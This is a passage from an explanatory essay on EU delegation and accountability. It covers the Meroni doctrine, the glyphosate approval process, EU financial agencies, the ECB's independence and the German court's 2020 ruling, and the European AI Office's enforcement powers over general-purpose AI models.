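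The Court agreed in 2012 and annulled the rules, but kept them in force until the EU replaced them. It held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. It also held that powers to stop people at sea and take them elsewhere could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. Some choices are therefore too political for the Council or the Commission to make without a new law, and even a choice the Commission may make can be too broad to give to an agency.

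In the short-selling case, Britain argued that Articles 290 and 291 were the only ways to delegate such powers, which would have excluded agencies. The Court disagreed, holding that the two articles are not exhaustive and that ESMA's power was part of a wider set of rules requiring professional expertise. As a result, when the legislature gives a power to an agency instead of the Commission, it can't block individual measures as it could under Article 290 unless it writes a similar right into the regulation.

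In finance, the EU often combines the two routes. ESMA and the EU authorities for banking and insurance draft technical standards, and the Commission adopts them under Article 290 or 291. Simoncini calls the procedure "byzantine" and says that it strongly limits the Commission's freedom to change the drafts. The Commission formally makes these rules, but the agencies decide most of their content.

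### Is the doctrine out of date?

Chamon argued in 2010 that lawyers had misread Meroni by applying it to agencies. The Brussels bodies in that case were private and stood outside the Community's structure, and the Court mainly worried that companies could not defend themselves. Modern agencies exist under public law, and much of their power came from national authorities, so the Commission had not delegated it. Chamon also suspected a political motive, because the Commission dislikes powerful rivals and a strict reading of Meroni helps restrain them.

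Patrin's archival research partly supports this account of 1958. The Advocate General did care most about protection in court, and delegation came up almost by accident. But the judges chose to write a broader rule, which is still binding law. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in 2024 that the Meroni doctrine applies according to how much discretion a body receives, and it relied on Meroni again in the ABLV case in 2025.

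Simoncini argues that the doctrine no longer describes what agencies do. The EU's aviation safety agency publishes specifications that are not legally binding but that the industry treats as binding. Bank regulators issue guidelines that national authorities may ignore only if they explain why. Judges have started to respond. In a 2021 case, the Court agreed to review the validity of such guidelines at a national court's request. Simoncini wants the Court to accept an agency's discretion wherever the legislature has already set the priorities. She also wants it to stop separating political from technical powers, because a technical assessment can involve value judgments.

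This proposal would change less than it seems to, because the short-selling judgment already comes close to it and someone would still have to decide whether a legislature had set its priorities or only listed goals. It would, however, describe more accurately what agencies do.

The democratic defence of Meroni is that voters should be able to find out who made the political choices and hold them to account. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission but has no equivalent power over the Single Resolution Board. The doctrine also resembles Tucker's condition that independent bodies should not make big choices about values. It has the advantage that a court enforces it, whereas Tucker's tests depend on legislators restraining themselves.

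This defence works well when the doctrine makes legislators write clear criteria, because they then have to settle the conflict between goals in public. It works much less well when the doctrine instead requires the Commission to sign off on the agency's decisions. Chamon points out that the Commission usually lacks the expertise to check an agency's work, and that if it had that expertise, there would be less reason to create the agency. If the Commission used its veto freely, political influence would return, and agencies would write proposals to survive the veto, as in Dessein's model.

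Meroni therefore makes it hard for the EU to create a trustee by ordinary legislation. An agency can independently apply criteria that others have written, but it can't hold a broad goal and choose how to pursue it. The European Central Bank can, because the treaties themselves give it that power. To give a pesticide or advanced AI agency the same power, governments would have to amend the treaties, and every member state would have to ratify the amendment.

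## EU agencies at work: scientific advice and political decisions

The Meroni doctrine is meant to keep political choices with institutions that voters can hold to account. Critics of the EU doubt that voters can hold even the Commission or the Council to account. This complaint, known as the "democratic deficit", has led to a long debate about how much of the EU's work needs voters' involvement.

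### Does expert government need an opposition?

Majone sees the EU as a regulatory state, one that writes rules for markets and has little money to hand out. In his view, good regulation corrects market failures and can benefit some people without making anyone worse off, but a parliamentary majority in charge of it would be tempted to favour its own supporters. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), he adds that most European voters want far-reaching economic integration but oppose political union, so a depoliticised EU is roughly what they have asked for.

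Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'*, compares the EU with real democracies instead of ideal ones. National governments also insulate their central banks, courts and technical regulators, and the EU looks unusually undemocratic because it specialises in these tasks. The EU was not mainly responsible for any of the five issues that mattered most to voters in most West European countries: health care, education, law and order, pensions and taxation. Moravcsik also argues that insulated officials may represent the public better than elected ones where a small, well-organised lobby would otherwise win, as protected industries often do against consumers.

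In *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006), Follesdal and Hix argue that many EU rules create losers. Opening a market hurts firms that sold only at home, and emission limits cost factory owners money. They accept that a food safety agency might work best without political interference, but only "once the laws and other standards are identified".

Follesdal and Hix also object that people work out what they want from government partly by watching parties argue. If no party contests EU policy, voters' lack of interest may be a result of insulating it from politics rather than a justification for doing so. Voters who dislike a policy also can't back an alternative set of EU leaders, so they may turn against the EU itself. Follesdal and Hix don't consider a good record enough, and want some mechanism to make future officials behave as well as present ones. Another reason for caution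 about relying on results is that outright regulatory failures are seldom advertised, as Majone himself later observed in *From regulatory state to a democratic default* (2014).

### From a company's studies to a binding rule

EU governments wanted uniform rules without giving the Commission much more power. Simoncini (2017), in *EU Agencies in the Internal Market*, quotes the political scientist Renaud Dehousse, who called this the paradox to which agencies owe their existence. The usual compromise is that an agency assesses the science while other institutions decide. For a pesticide's active ingredient, it works like this:

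1. A company submits safety studies, and one or more national authorities write a first assessment.
2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the assessment with national experts and publishes its conclusion.
3. The Commission proposes to approve or refuse the substance, and may attach conditions.
4. A committee of national officials votes. A qualified majority needs 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. If that majority is in favour, the Commission must adopt the measure.
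5. If there is no qualified majority either way, governments vote again in an appeal committee. If that vote is deadlocked too, the Commission may adopt the measure anyway.

The last two steps follow the comitology procedure. An abstention makes it harder to reach the majority needed for approval, but it doesn't count towards a majority for rejection. A government that wants a pesticide to stay on sale without voting for it can therefore abstain and leave the decision to the Commission.

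The European Parliament has no vote in this procedure. It can object that a measure goes beyond the Commission's powers, but the Commission may keep the measure after reconsidering it.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup and the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to be carcinogenic. The European Chemicals Agency, which classifies substances by the dangers they pose, decided in March 2017 that the evidence didn't justify labelling it a carcinogen.

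A common explanation is that the cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while EFSA asks whether people are exposed to enough of it to matter. That can't be the whole explanation, because EFSA's conclusion about cancer also concerned whether glyphosate could cause it. The two bodies also used different evidence. EFSA considered unpublished company studies, while the cancer agency relied on public ones and gave more weight to tests of commercial mixtures. (The scientific argument continues. Nacer (2026), in *Glyphosate : une institution scientifique américaine confirme sa cancérogénicité*, reports that a US federal research institute published a large reassessment in November 2026, so far without any effect on American rules.)

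In October 2017 campaigners submitted a European citizens' initiative, a procedure that lets a million people ask the Commission to propose a law. The more than one million signatories wanted a ban on glyphosate, EU targets for reducing pesticide use, and approvals based only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The Parliament also called for a glyphosate phase-out that month in a non-binding resolution.

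The Commission proposed renewing glyphosate's approval for five years. On 9 November 2017, 14 of the 28 governments voted for the proposal, nine voted against and five abstained, which wasn't enough to adopt or reject it. The governments eventually approved it in the appeal committee on 27 November, after Germany switched from abstaining to voting in favour. The German agriculture minister had approved the switch over the environment minister's objection, which broke the government's own rules, and Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked him.

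In its reply to the initiative that December, the Commission refused a ban, relying on the agencies' findings. It also rejected the demand that public authorities commission the studies, saying that companies should pay to prove their products safe, but it promised to make the studies more open. The resulting law took effect in March 2021. Companies still choose and pay the laboratories, but they must now notify EFSA of safety studies before starting them, which makes it harder to hide bad results. EFSA publishes the studies it receives, and the Commission can ask it to commission a check on disputed evidence.

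The next renewal began before these rules applied. In July 2023 EFSA reported no "critical area of concern", a term it reserves for problems that affect every proposed use of a substance. It did find a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses. It also noted missing data and said experts had no agreed method for assessing harm to biodiversity.

The condition Follesdal and Hix set for insulating a food safety agency was therefore only partly met. EU law forbids "unacceptable" effects on the environment, and deciding how much harm to voles or wild plants to accept requires a value judgment, as it did with bees.

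The Commission proposed renewing the approval of glyphosate for ten years, but governments failed to reach a qualified majority in October 2023 and again in November. Most voted in favour, but France, Germany and Italy abstained in the November vote. Those three have about 47% of the EU's population, so the supporters could not have reached the 65% that a qualified majority requires. The German coalition had promised to take glyphosate off the market, but its parties disagreed about the EU vote. The Commission then renewed the approval until December 2033, with conditions that included a ban on spraying crops to dry them before harvest.

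Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker complained in 2016 that governments forced such decisions on the Commission. In 2017 the Commission proposed publishing each country's vote and ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee. The 2023 proposal would have passed if abstentions had been ignored, because few countries voted against it. Governments let the reform stall, as the theory of blame-shifting would predict.

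### What the judges have decided so far

On 19 November 2025 the EU's General Court ruled on a related measure, the fourth extension of glyphosate's approval, which had kept it on sale for a year while EFSA finished its work. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Plant protection products* (2025), such extensions must be exceptional and last exactly as long as the procedure needs. The Commission must also check whether the company helped cause the delay. The judges annulled the Commission's refusals to review extensions for glyphosate and two other substances.

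The ruling didn't cancel the ten-year renewal. Bayer, which makes Roundup, had argued that the renewal left the environmental group Aurelia Stiftung with nothing to gain from the lawsuit, but the judges decided the case anyway (EU General Court, *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission*, 2025). The group sued again in September 2026, alleging in a press release that the Commission was refusing to carry out the judgment (APA-OTS, *Glyphosat*, 2026).

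Other groups are challenging the renewal itself. In June 2024, the Commission rejected a request to reconsider it, according to Agence Europe's *PAN Europe to lodge an appeal before EU Court of Justice* (2024). By 30 October 2026, nearly three years into the ten-year renewal, the General Court had not ruled on a challenge it had heard in April, as one of the claimants complains in Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026).

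The Commission renewed the approval of another pesticide, the insecticide cypermethrin, even though EFSA had found no safe use under realistic conditions. The Commission relied on measures to reduce the danger, including a 99% cut in spray drift. Agence Europe's *EU General Court dismisses PAN Europe's action* reports that the General Court accepted this, reasoning that the Commission manages risks and can impose measures that make them acceptable.

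The Court of Justice later found the renewal unlawful. The winning side's account, PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, says the Commission needs strong, evidence-based reasons to depart from EFSA's conclusions. If so, EFSA's advice limits the Commission more than the word "advice" suggests, though the Commission still decides.

The citizens' initiative itself did not entitle its organisers to a law. But another initiative, against caged farming, gathered nearly 1.4 million signatures and won in court in November 2026, as Euronews' *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?* (2026) reports. The Commission had promised in 2021 to propose a ban on cages and then failed to do it. It had never promised to ban glyphosate, so opponents of glyphosate can't use the same argument.

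Legislators may also weaken the renewal procedure. *La parole des scientifiques est bafouée* (Moreau, 2026) reports that national governments agreed in September 2026 on a reform that would prolong many pesticide approvals. Parliament has postponed its vote on unlimited approvals until 2027, according to *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (Boursorama, 2026). Unlimited approvals would save regulators work, but companies would no longer have a fixed date on which they must defend a product again.

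### Who answers for the weedkiller?

Each participant in the glyphosate decision answers to somebody, but to different people and for different parts of it:

| Stage | Who acts | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | National authorities and EFSA | National governments; for EFSA, the European Parliament and auditors |
| Proposal | The Commission | The Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission |
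| Committee votes | National governments | National parliaments and voters, if they learn how their government voted |
| Decision after a deadlock | The Commission | The Parliament and EU courts |
| Permission to sell each product | National authorities | National parliaments and courts |

The committee votes are the hardest to follow, because the Commission has traditionally published totals without showing how each country voted. Moravcsik's defence of the EU relies heavily on governments answering at home for what they do in Brussels, which works poorly if a minister can abstain unnoticed and then blame the Commission. The Commission also withheld documents on pesticide approvals from ClientEarth, and in March 2026 the General Court ruled that it should have given access to them (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026, *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*).

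National governments also have more power after the EU decision than they imply when they complain. The EU approves only the active ingredient. PAN Europe's *Administrative court of Toulouse confirms ban on glyphosate products* describes how a member state can refuse or withdraw permission for individual products, or restrict their use. A government needs legal grounds for this, but one that abstained from the EU vote can't claim it had no further role.

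### Medicines: advice that usually settles the matter

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also only advises. Its committee of experts, nominated by national regulators, assesses new drugs. The Commission has the legal power to authorise them, but it almost always follows the committee's opinion.

Part of the reason is that the committee judges only a drug's quality, safety and efficacy. National health systems decide whether the drug is worth its price, which is one of the most divisive questions. Disputes between patients who want a drug and taxpayers who would fund it therefore take place outside the committee. Pesticide approval is not divided this way, because the same decision settles both what harm is likely and how much is acceptable.

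The Commission can still ask an agency to reconsider its advice before acting on it. In November 2024, the EMA's committee recommended the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab for a limited group of patients. The Commission asked the committee to consider new safety information, but the committee kept its view. National governments then failed to reach a qualified majority for or against authorisation, and the Commission authorised the drug in April 2025. The procedure was much the same as for glyphosate, but it received little attention outside medicine.

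The EMA gets about nine-tenths of its income from drug company fees, so it depends on a steady flow of applications. This doesn't prove regulatory capture, since companies must pay whether or not their applications succeed.

### Agencies that fine firms themselves

Two financial agencies do more than give advice. ESMA, which has an emergency power over short selling that Britain challenged unsuccessfully, also supervises credit rating agencies and the firms that keep records of derivatives trades. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU set up in 2024, is due to begin supervising 40 large cross-border financial groups in 2028. Both can investigate and fine firms without going through a national regulator.

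| | ESMA | AMLA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides cases | The heads of the national regulators | The chair and five other full-time members |
| Appointing the chair | ESMA's board draws up a shortlist; the Council appoints with the Parliament's consent | The Commission draws up a shortlist; the Council appoints with the Parliament's consent |
| Term | Five years, renewable once | Four years, renewable once |
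| Dismissing the chair | The Council, for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the job's conditions | The same |
| Funding | National regulators, the EU budget and fees | The EU budget and fees |
| First appeal | An independent board whose decision binds ESMA | A review board that gives an opinion |
| Further appeal | EU courts | EU courts |

EU law also forbids both agencies to take instructions from governments or EU institutions. The chairs have similar formal protection, but the ESMA chair's job security matters less because national regulators hold the votes, and their own job security depends on 27 different sets of national rules.

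A board of national supervisors can find it hard to criticise its own members. In April 2019 such a board at the European Banking Authority rejected a draft finding by the authority's staff that the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law in overseeing Danske Bank. About €200 billion, much of it suspicious, had passed through the bank's Estonian branch. The design of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is partly a response to such failures. National supervisors sit on its general board, while a separate full-time executive board takes decisions about individual firms.

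ESMA's appeal board can reverse a penalty. In 2018 ESMA fined five Nordic banks for publishing what amounted to credit ratings without registering as rating agencies. The appeal board agreed that the banks had broken the rules but found that they had not been negligent, so the fines no longer applied. AMLA's review board is weaker, because AMLA has to consider its opinion but may adopt the same decision again.

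### Who watches the agencies?

ESMA and AMLA report to the European Parliament and the Council and must answer their questions, which makes the agencies accountable to both institutions in Bovens's sense. Bruegel describes the agencies as legally accountable only to the Court of Justice, which is a fair description of who can annul a fine.

Most agencies have a management board with a seat for every member state. The board approves the budget and work plan and usually appoints the director. National officials often know the field well, so they can spot bad work, but they may also protect their own country's interests. At EFSA and the EMA, scientific committees write the opinions, so the board can't vote for a convenient finding. At ESMA, by contrast, the national regulators decide the cases themselves.

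The Parliament questions agency heads and votes each year on whether to approve how an agency spent its money, a procedure called budget discharge. In 2012 it delayed discharge for EFSA and the EMA over experts' links to industry, and both tightened their rules. It refused discharge to Frontex in October 2022 over the border agency's conduct in 2020, including its handling of alleged abuses of migrants' rights. The refusal didn't cut the budget or remove anyone, and the director had already resigned. Discharge seems to work mainly by embarrassing agencies. It also doesn't cover all of them. The EU's trade mark office is funded by its own fees, and a committee of national officials approves its accounts.

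The European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit office, checks agencies' accounts and sometimes their conduct. In 2012 it examined four agencies, including EFSA and the EMA, and found that none managed conflicts of interest adequately. Its findings gave the Parliament specific issues to raise.

Courts have the strongest powers, but they can use them only if someone has the right to sue. In 2020 the Court of Justice dismissed the Brussels region's challenge to the 2017 glyphosate renewal because the decision didn't directly concern the region in the legal sense. A 2021 reform gave environmental groups a way around this requirement. They can ask the Commission to review general environmental measures and then challenge a refusal in court. Aurelia Stiftung won its case this way.

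Nobody has an equivalent right in financial supervision. A bank can appeal a fine from AMLA, but people harmed by money laundering that AMLA overlooked will usually have no decision to challenge. The Parliament and the auditors would have to notice the leniency themselves.

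## The European Central Bank and its limits

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro, gets its powers from the EU treaties, so the Meroni doctrine doesn't limit it the way it limits EU agencies. It is the closest thing the EU has to a pure trustee. Its job has grown much larger since 2012, but the rules that protect it have barely changed.

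### Independence by treaty

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU forbids the ECB and the national central banks to seek or take instructions from any government, EU institution or other body. Governments also promise not to try to influence these banks' decision-makers.

Other rules also protect the ECB's independence. The six members of its Executive Board serve eight-year terms and can't be reappointed. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss them, and only if the ECB's governing bodies ask it to. The governors of the national central banks, who set interest rates together with the board, can challenge their removal before the Court. In 2019 the Court annulled Latvia's suspension of its governor during a corruption inquiry, because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. The ECB also funds itself from its own income, so no parliament votes on its budget.

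Most independent central banks work under a statute that their national parliament could rewrite, as Congress could for the US Federal Reserve. Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects the ECB's independence, and changing it would take the agreement of all 27 EU countries, including the six that don't use the euro. Italian voters who think the ECB has too much freedom can't change this through a national election alone, and the euro area has no elections of its own.

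The ECB even decides what price stability means. The treaty makes it the primary objective but gives no number. The ECB first aimed for inflation below 2%, then for "below, but close to, 2%", and since 2021 for exactly 2%. These changes were small and economists had respectable reasons for them, but no elected politician had to approve them. In Britain the government sets the target. Under Tucker's tests, the legislature would set it.

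### How the job grew

The commitment argument justifies protecting a central bank from politicians who would like a boom before an election. It gives much less support for letting the bank decide which government's bonds to buy. Every change in interest rates moves money between savers and borrowers, so a test that excluded any measure with distributive effects would rule out all monetary policy. A better test is whether the ECB had to choose whom to help.

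In July 2012 investors feared that the euro would break up, and Spain was paying more than 7% to borrow for ten years. The ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. That September the ECB offered to buy the bonds of governments in trouble, on the technical ground that fear of a break-up was keeping its low interest rates from reaching Spanish and Italian borrowers. The purchases would also have made borrowing cheaper for some governments at a risk shared by all. But the offer applied only to countries that had agreed a rescue programme with the other governments, so elected politicians would largely have chosen who got help. The promise alone calmed the markets, and the ECB never bought a bond under the scheme.

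In March 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale because inflation was too low and interest rates were already near zero. By November 2019 the euro area's central banks held almost €2.1 trillion of public-sector bonds. They divided the purchases among countries according to each country's share of the ECB's capital, which depends on the size of its population and economy. This formula left the ECB little choice about which governments to favour, but the purchases helped people who owned houses and shares more than people who had only savings accounts.

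The ECB later gave itself more discretion over which bonds to buy. During the pandemic it allowed itself to depart from the formula, in a programme that grew to €1.85 trillion. In 2022 it announced that it might buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing costs had risen without good reason. The ECB judges whether the rise is justified and whether the government's policies are sound, and the country no longer has to be in a rescue programme to qualify. Whether investors are right to distrust a government's budget is partly a technical question, but the ECB's judgment can determine whether that government survives.

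The ECB acquired its role in bank supervision differently. It took on the role in 2014, after governments voted unanimously to transfer it under a treaty clause written for the purpose. Supervisors impose losses on particular people, such as the shareholders of Banco Popular. But the law set up a separate supervisory board, and the European Parliament must approve its chair.

The ECB's climate policy rests on its secondary objective, to support the EU's general economic policies where this doesn't endanger price stability. The aims of those policies include growth, employment and environmental protection, and the treaty does not rank them. From October 2022 the ECB favoured companies with better climate records when it bought corporate bonds. Measuring how floods or carbon prices could reduce a bond's value is technical work, but giving greener firms cheaper finance to speed up their growth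 is industrial policy.

Ignoring the climate isn't neutral either, because high interest rates hurt wind farms more than gas plants. Most of a wind farm's costs come before it sells any power. In *How the ECB can stay in a 'good place'*, Grünewald and Schoenmaker (2025) recommended that the ECB analyse how its rates affect the green transition, along with the trade-offs between its roles. The ECB could publish such an analysis without claiming the right to settle those trade-offs.

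### Who may judge the central bank?

Opponents of the 2012 offer, among them the Bavarian politician Peter Gauweiler, took it to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They argued that rescuing governments was economic policy, which the treaties leave mostly to member states, and that the ECB was evading a ban on financing governments directly. In 2014 the German judges referred the case to the Court of Justice, the first such referral in their court's history, and made clear that they agreed with much of the complaint.

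The Court of Justice upheld the scheme in *Gauweiler* in June 2015. It classified the scheme by its aim, which was to make the ECB's interest rate policy work across the euro area, and treated the help to governments as a side effect. It gave the ECB broad discretion over technical choices and forecasts, but required it to give reasons. The ECB also needed safeguards, such as not announcing purchases in advance, so that governments could not count on a buyer for their debt. The German court accepted the ruling in 2016.

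The purchases that began in 2015 led to a second case, *Weiss*. In December 2018 the Court of Justice upheld them too, asking only whether the ECB had made a "manifest" error. This time the German judges refused to follow that ruling, and on 5 May 2020 they held by seven votes to one that both the ECB and the Court of Justice had exceeded their powers (Freshfields, *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs*, 2020).

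Their argument depended on proportionality, the principle that a public body should not do more than its aim requires or cause harm out of proportion to the benefit. A water company, for example, might have the right to dig up roads but no authority over traffic. It could close a street to mend a pipe. But if it closed every main road for three years, it would be deciding the city's traffic policy, and people could reasonably ask whether it had weighed the disruption to traffic against the benefit of the repairs.

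In *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the judges of the German Federal Constitutional Court thought the ECB had similarly explained why it wanted higher inflation without showing that it had weighed this against the effects on savers, tenants, banks and government budgets. They argued that a light standard of review would let the ECB gradually widen its powers. They also warned that an ECB with enormous bond holdings might become dependent on national politics, because it could no longer sell the bonds without endangering the euro.

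The German judges found that the ECB had not given enough information for anyone to tell whether the purchases were proportionate. They did not find that the purchases were disproportionate or that the ECB had broken the ban on financing governments. They had no authority over the ECB, so they gave orders to German institutions. The government and parliament had to press the ECB for an assessment, and the Bundesbank had to stop taking part in the purchases after three months unless the ECB produced one.

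This was hard to reconcile with Article 130, under which governments promise not to influence the ECB. It also threatened the unity of EU law, since courts in 26 other countries could claim the same right. The Court of Justice replied three days later that it alone could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*.

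Another criticism is that the judgment replaced one unelected body with another. Tucker had already argued in The Regulatory Review that if central banks suffer from a democratic deficit, "the judiciary cannot cure it." The German court's defence is that it asked for reasons and left the policy to the ECB, much as the Court of Justice had objected in 1958 to a levy that nobody could check. This defence is partly fair, but judges also influence the result when they list the effects that a central bank must weigh. The German court's summary mentions losses to savers and the survival of unviable firms, but not jobs. The court also required the ECB to balance tenants' interests against savers', a kind of judgment that a narrow mandate was supposed to spare the bank.

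The dispute ended without anyone clearly backing down. The ECB discussed proportionality at its June 2020 meeting, published an account of the discussion and let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In July the Bundestag declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. In 2021 the German court rejected attempts to enforce its judgment further. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany that June and closed them in December, after the German government formally accepted the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat. The ECB now regularly considers proportionality in its decisions, so the judges got better reasons from the bank, but they didn't change how many bonds it bought.

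### Four hearings a year

Elected politicians question the ECB mainly through the "monetary dialogue", a series of quarterly hearings at the European Parliament. The treaty requires the ECB to present an annual report to Parliament, and Parliament added the quarterly hearings through its own rules of procedure. ECB presidents have attended almost all of them. Each hearing usually lasts about two hours. Members can ask about anything, but they can't change an interest rate, cut the ECB's budget or dismiss the president. The dialogue therefore provides information and debate, and the president risks at most bad publicity.

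*Oversight, Accountability, or Influence?* (Kreppel and Tomasi 2025) classifies 2,258 questions that members of the European Parliament asked between 2005 and 2024. Half asked what the ECB was doing or planned to do. About 26% asked why it had done something, and 18% suggested what it or someone else should do. Most of the rest were unrelated to the ECB's role.

The odds that a question asked for a justification were about three times as high if it came from a group that Kreppel and Tomasi classed as politically extreme. Many members of these groups oppose the euro itself and may not be open to persuasion. Members of the large mainstream parties, whose displeasure would worry the ECB more, tended to ask for facts. However, the odds that a question asked for a justification rose by about 2% a year, or roughly half over the whole period. The study covers only the questions, and an ECB president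 may justify a decision without being asked. Earlier research that Kreppel and Tomasi review found that many questions had little to do with the ECB's mandate, and that the ECB's opening statements often did not cover topics the committee had chosen in advance.

Parliament also passes a yearly resolution on the ECB. The European Parliament's *European Central Bank* (2026), which passed in February by 443 votes to 71, asks the bank to phase out its government bond purchases and to investigate why inflation rose so much after the pandemic. It also says that the ECB should consider climate change only as far as it affects price stability. The campaign group Positive Money called the resolution "regressive on climate" in *European Parliament adopts 2025 ECB Annual Resolution* (2026). The ECB has published its written answers to these resolutions since 2016, but it doesn't have to follow them.

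In *An EP-ECB interinstitutional agreement on monetary policy*, a study for the Green group in the European Parliament, Van 't Klooster and Grünewald argue that the ECB has moved far beyond the original reading of its mandate while its accountability has hardly changed. They propose a formal agreement between Parliament and the ECB. In 2023 the two institutions settled for an exchange of letters that mostly recorded their existing practice.

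### A well-timed resignation

Appointments are the politicians' strongest remaining influence. National leaders choose the ECB's president by qualified majority, and Parliament is only consulted. On 29 October 2026 Christine Lagarde announced that she would leave in February 2027, nearly nine months early. Her departure lets leaders choose a successor before France's presidential election. McHugh (2026), in *ECB's president Christine Lagarde is resigning nine months early*, notes that the far-right politician Marine Le Pen might win that election.

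Lagarde said she wanted more freedom to speak about public issues, and has not said she meant to influence the succession. Two prominent German economists welcomed the timing. But Markus Ferber, a German member of the European Parliament, asked whether the ECB was making itself dependent on national election dates, according to Xinhua's *Lagarde's early exit raises questions over ECB independence, policy outlook* (2026). Politicians on the French left and far right accused President Macron of arranging the departure, which his circle denied.

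Ferber had a point, because voters can influence the ECB only indirectly, when the people who run it are chosen. A French president hostile to the euro could not have vetoed a candidate alone, but national leaders usually bargain over several ECB posts at once, and France would have had a say.

On 26 November leaders chose Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, as the bank's next president, to be formally appointed in December. Parliament had asked in February for shortlists, but the leaders settled on one name for each of the three vacant posts before consulting it. McHugh and McNeil (2026), in *Leaders choose Spain's former central bank head*, call the consultation a formality and quote an analyst who thinks that many indebted governments would prefer a president inclined towards low interest rates, at a time when inflation is 4%. Under Rogoff's model, governments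 should choose the opposite kind of banker. But the president has only one of the 21 votes on interest rates, so the choice may matter less than the bargaining over it suggests.

### Tasks that outgrow their justification

Both the ECB and the politicians had reasons to let the bank's role grow. The bank could act within days when governments needed months, and governments got cheaper borrowing without having to vote for a bailout. But the case for insulating the ECB from politics rests on a particular task, fighting inflation, and the insulation protects the whole institution. Any other task the ECB takes on gets the same protection, whether or not that task would pass Tucker's tests.

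Legislators can avoid this by authorising each new task separately and deciding how much independence it needs, as they did for bank supervision. They can also make emergency powers depend on a decision by elected politicians, as the 2012 scheme did and the 2022 one does not. However, a crisis can spread while parliaments argue. In October 2011, Slovakia's government fell over a vote to enlarge the euro's rescue fund. Letting an independent body act first might therefore be the lesser evil, provided its emergency measures lapse unless legislators later approve them.

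Parliament has tried to influence the digital euro, a proposed electronic form of cash, at an early stage. In 2025 it voted by 378 to 233 for a resolution stating that the ECB should not decide alone when and how to introduce the digital euro, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *European Central Bank*. Legislators have bargaining power here because the ECB can build the technology, but only a law can oblige shops to accept it.

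## The EU AI Office: enforcement kept inside the Commission

The EU gave the European AI Office, which enforces its AI rules, very little independence, although its central bank has more than almost any other public body. The Office supervises the companies that make the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates with the United States over tariffs.

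### From an independent body to a department

In June 2023, the European Parliament agreed its position on the draft AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Parliament wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. National supervisors would have held the votes on its management board, and the Commission would have had a seat without a vote. But the office would have had little power, because it would mostly have coordinated and advised national regulators.

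The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* created the AI Office before the AI Act became law. It put the Office inside the Commission's department for digital policy, under that department's yearly management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. The first officials were to come from within the department. The AI Act kept this arrangement and defines any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

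The Office therefore has none of the protections that the hypothetical Pesticide Board had. Its head has no protected term, its money comes from the Commission's budget, and no rule stops the commissioners from instructing it. The treaties protect the Commission as a whole from national governments, so a French minister can't order it to go easy on the French AI company Mistral. But nothing similar protects the Office's engineers from pressure by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology.

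The 2024 decision also requires the Office to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and to contribute to Europe's competitiveness. Tucker's tests would require the decision to rank these goals against safety, but it doesn't. Keeping a risky model off the market might protect the public but also hold back European firms that wanted to build on it.

Legislators left the choice of enforcer open. Article 112 of the Act, which Bruegel quotes, requires an assessment in 2029 of "the structure of enforcement and the possible need for a Union agency". The Commission will write this assessment, so it will judge whether to give up its own power. Parliament and the Council will receive the assessment, but they normally can't pass a law that the Commission hasn't proposed.

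### Powers over the models

The rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

1. The Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence that a company is following the rules.
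2. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The company has to provide access, which can include the source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it from the EU market.

The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

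Only providers of the most capable models have extra duties for "systemic risk", roughly harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can add other models on its own initiative, subject to review by the Court of Justice.

Much of the work happens before the Commission uses any of these powers. A company can offer commitments during talks with the Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where these aren't enough. Dialogue is quick and suits a small staff, but it provides less accountability than a formal case because it need not end in a decision that outsiders can read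 or a court can review.

On 11 September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That threat is credible for a model that runs on its maker's servers, but much weaker for an open-weight model, because a recall wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### A panel that can warn but not decide

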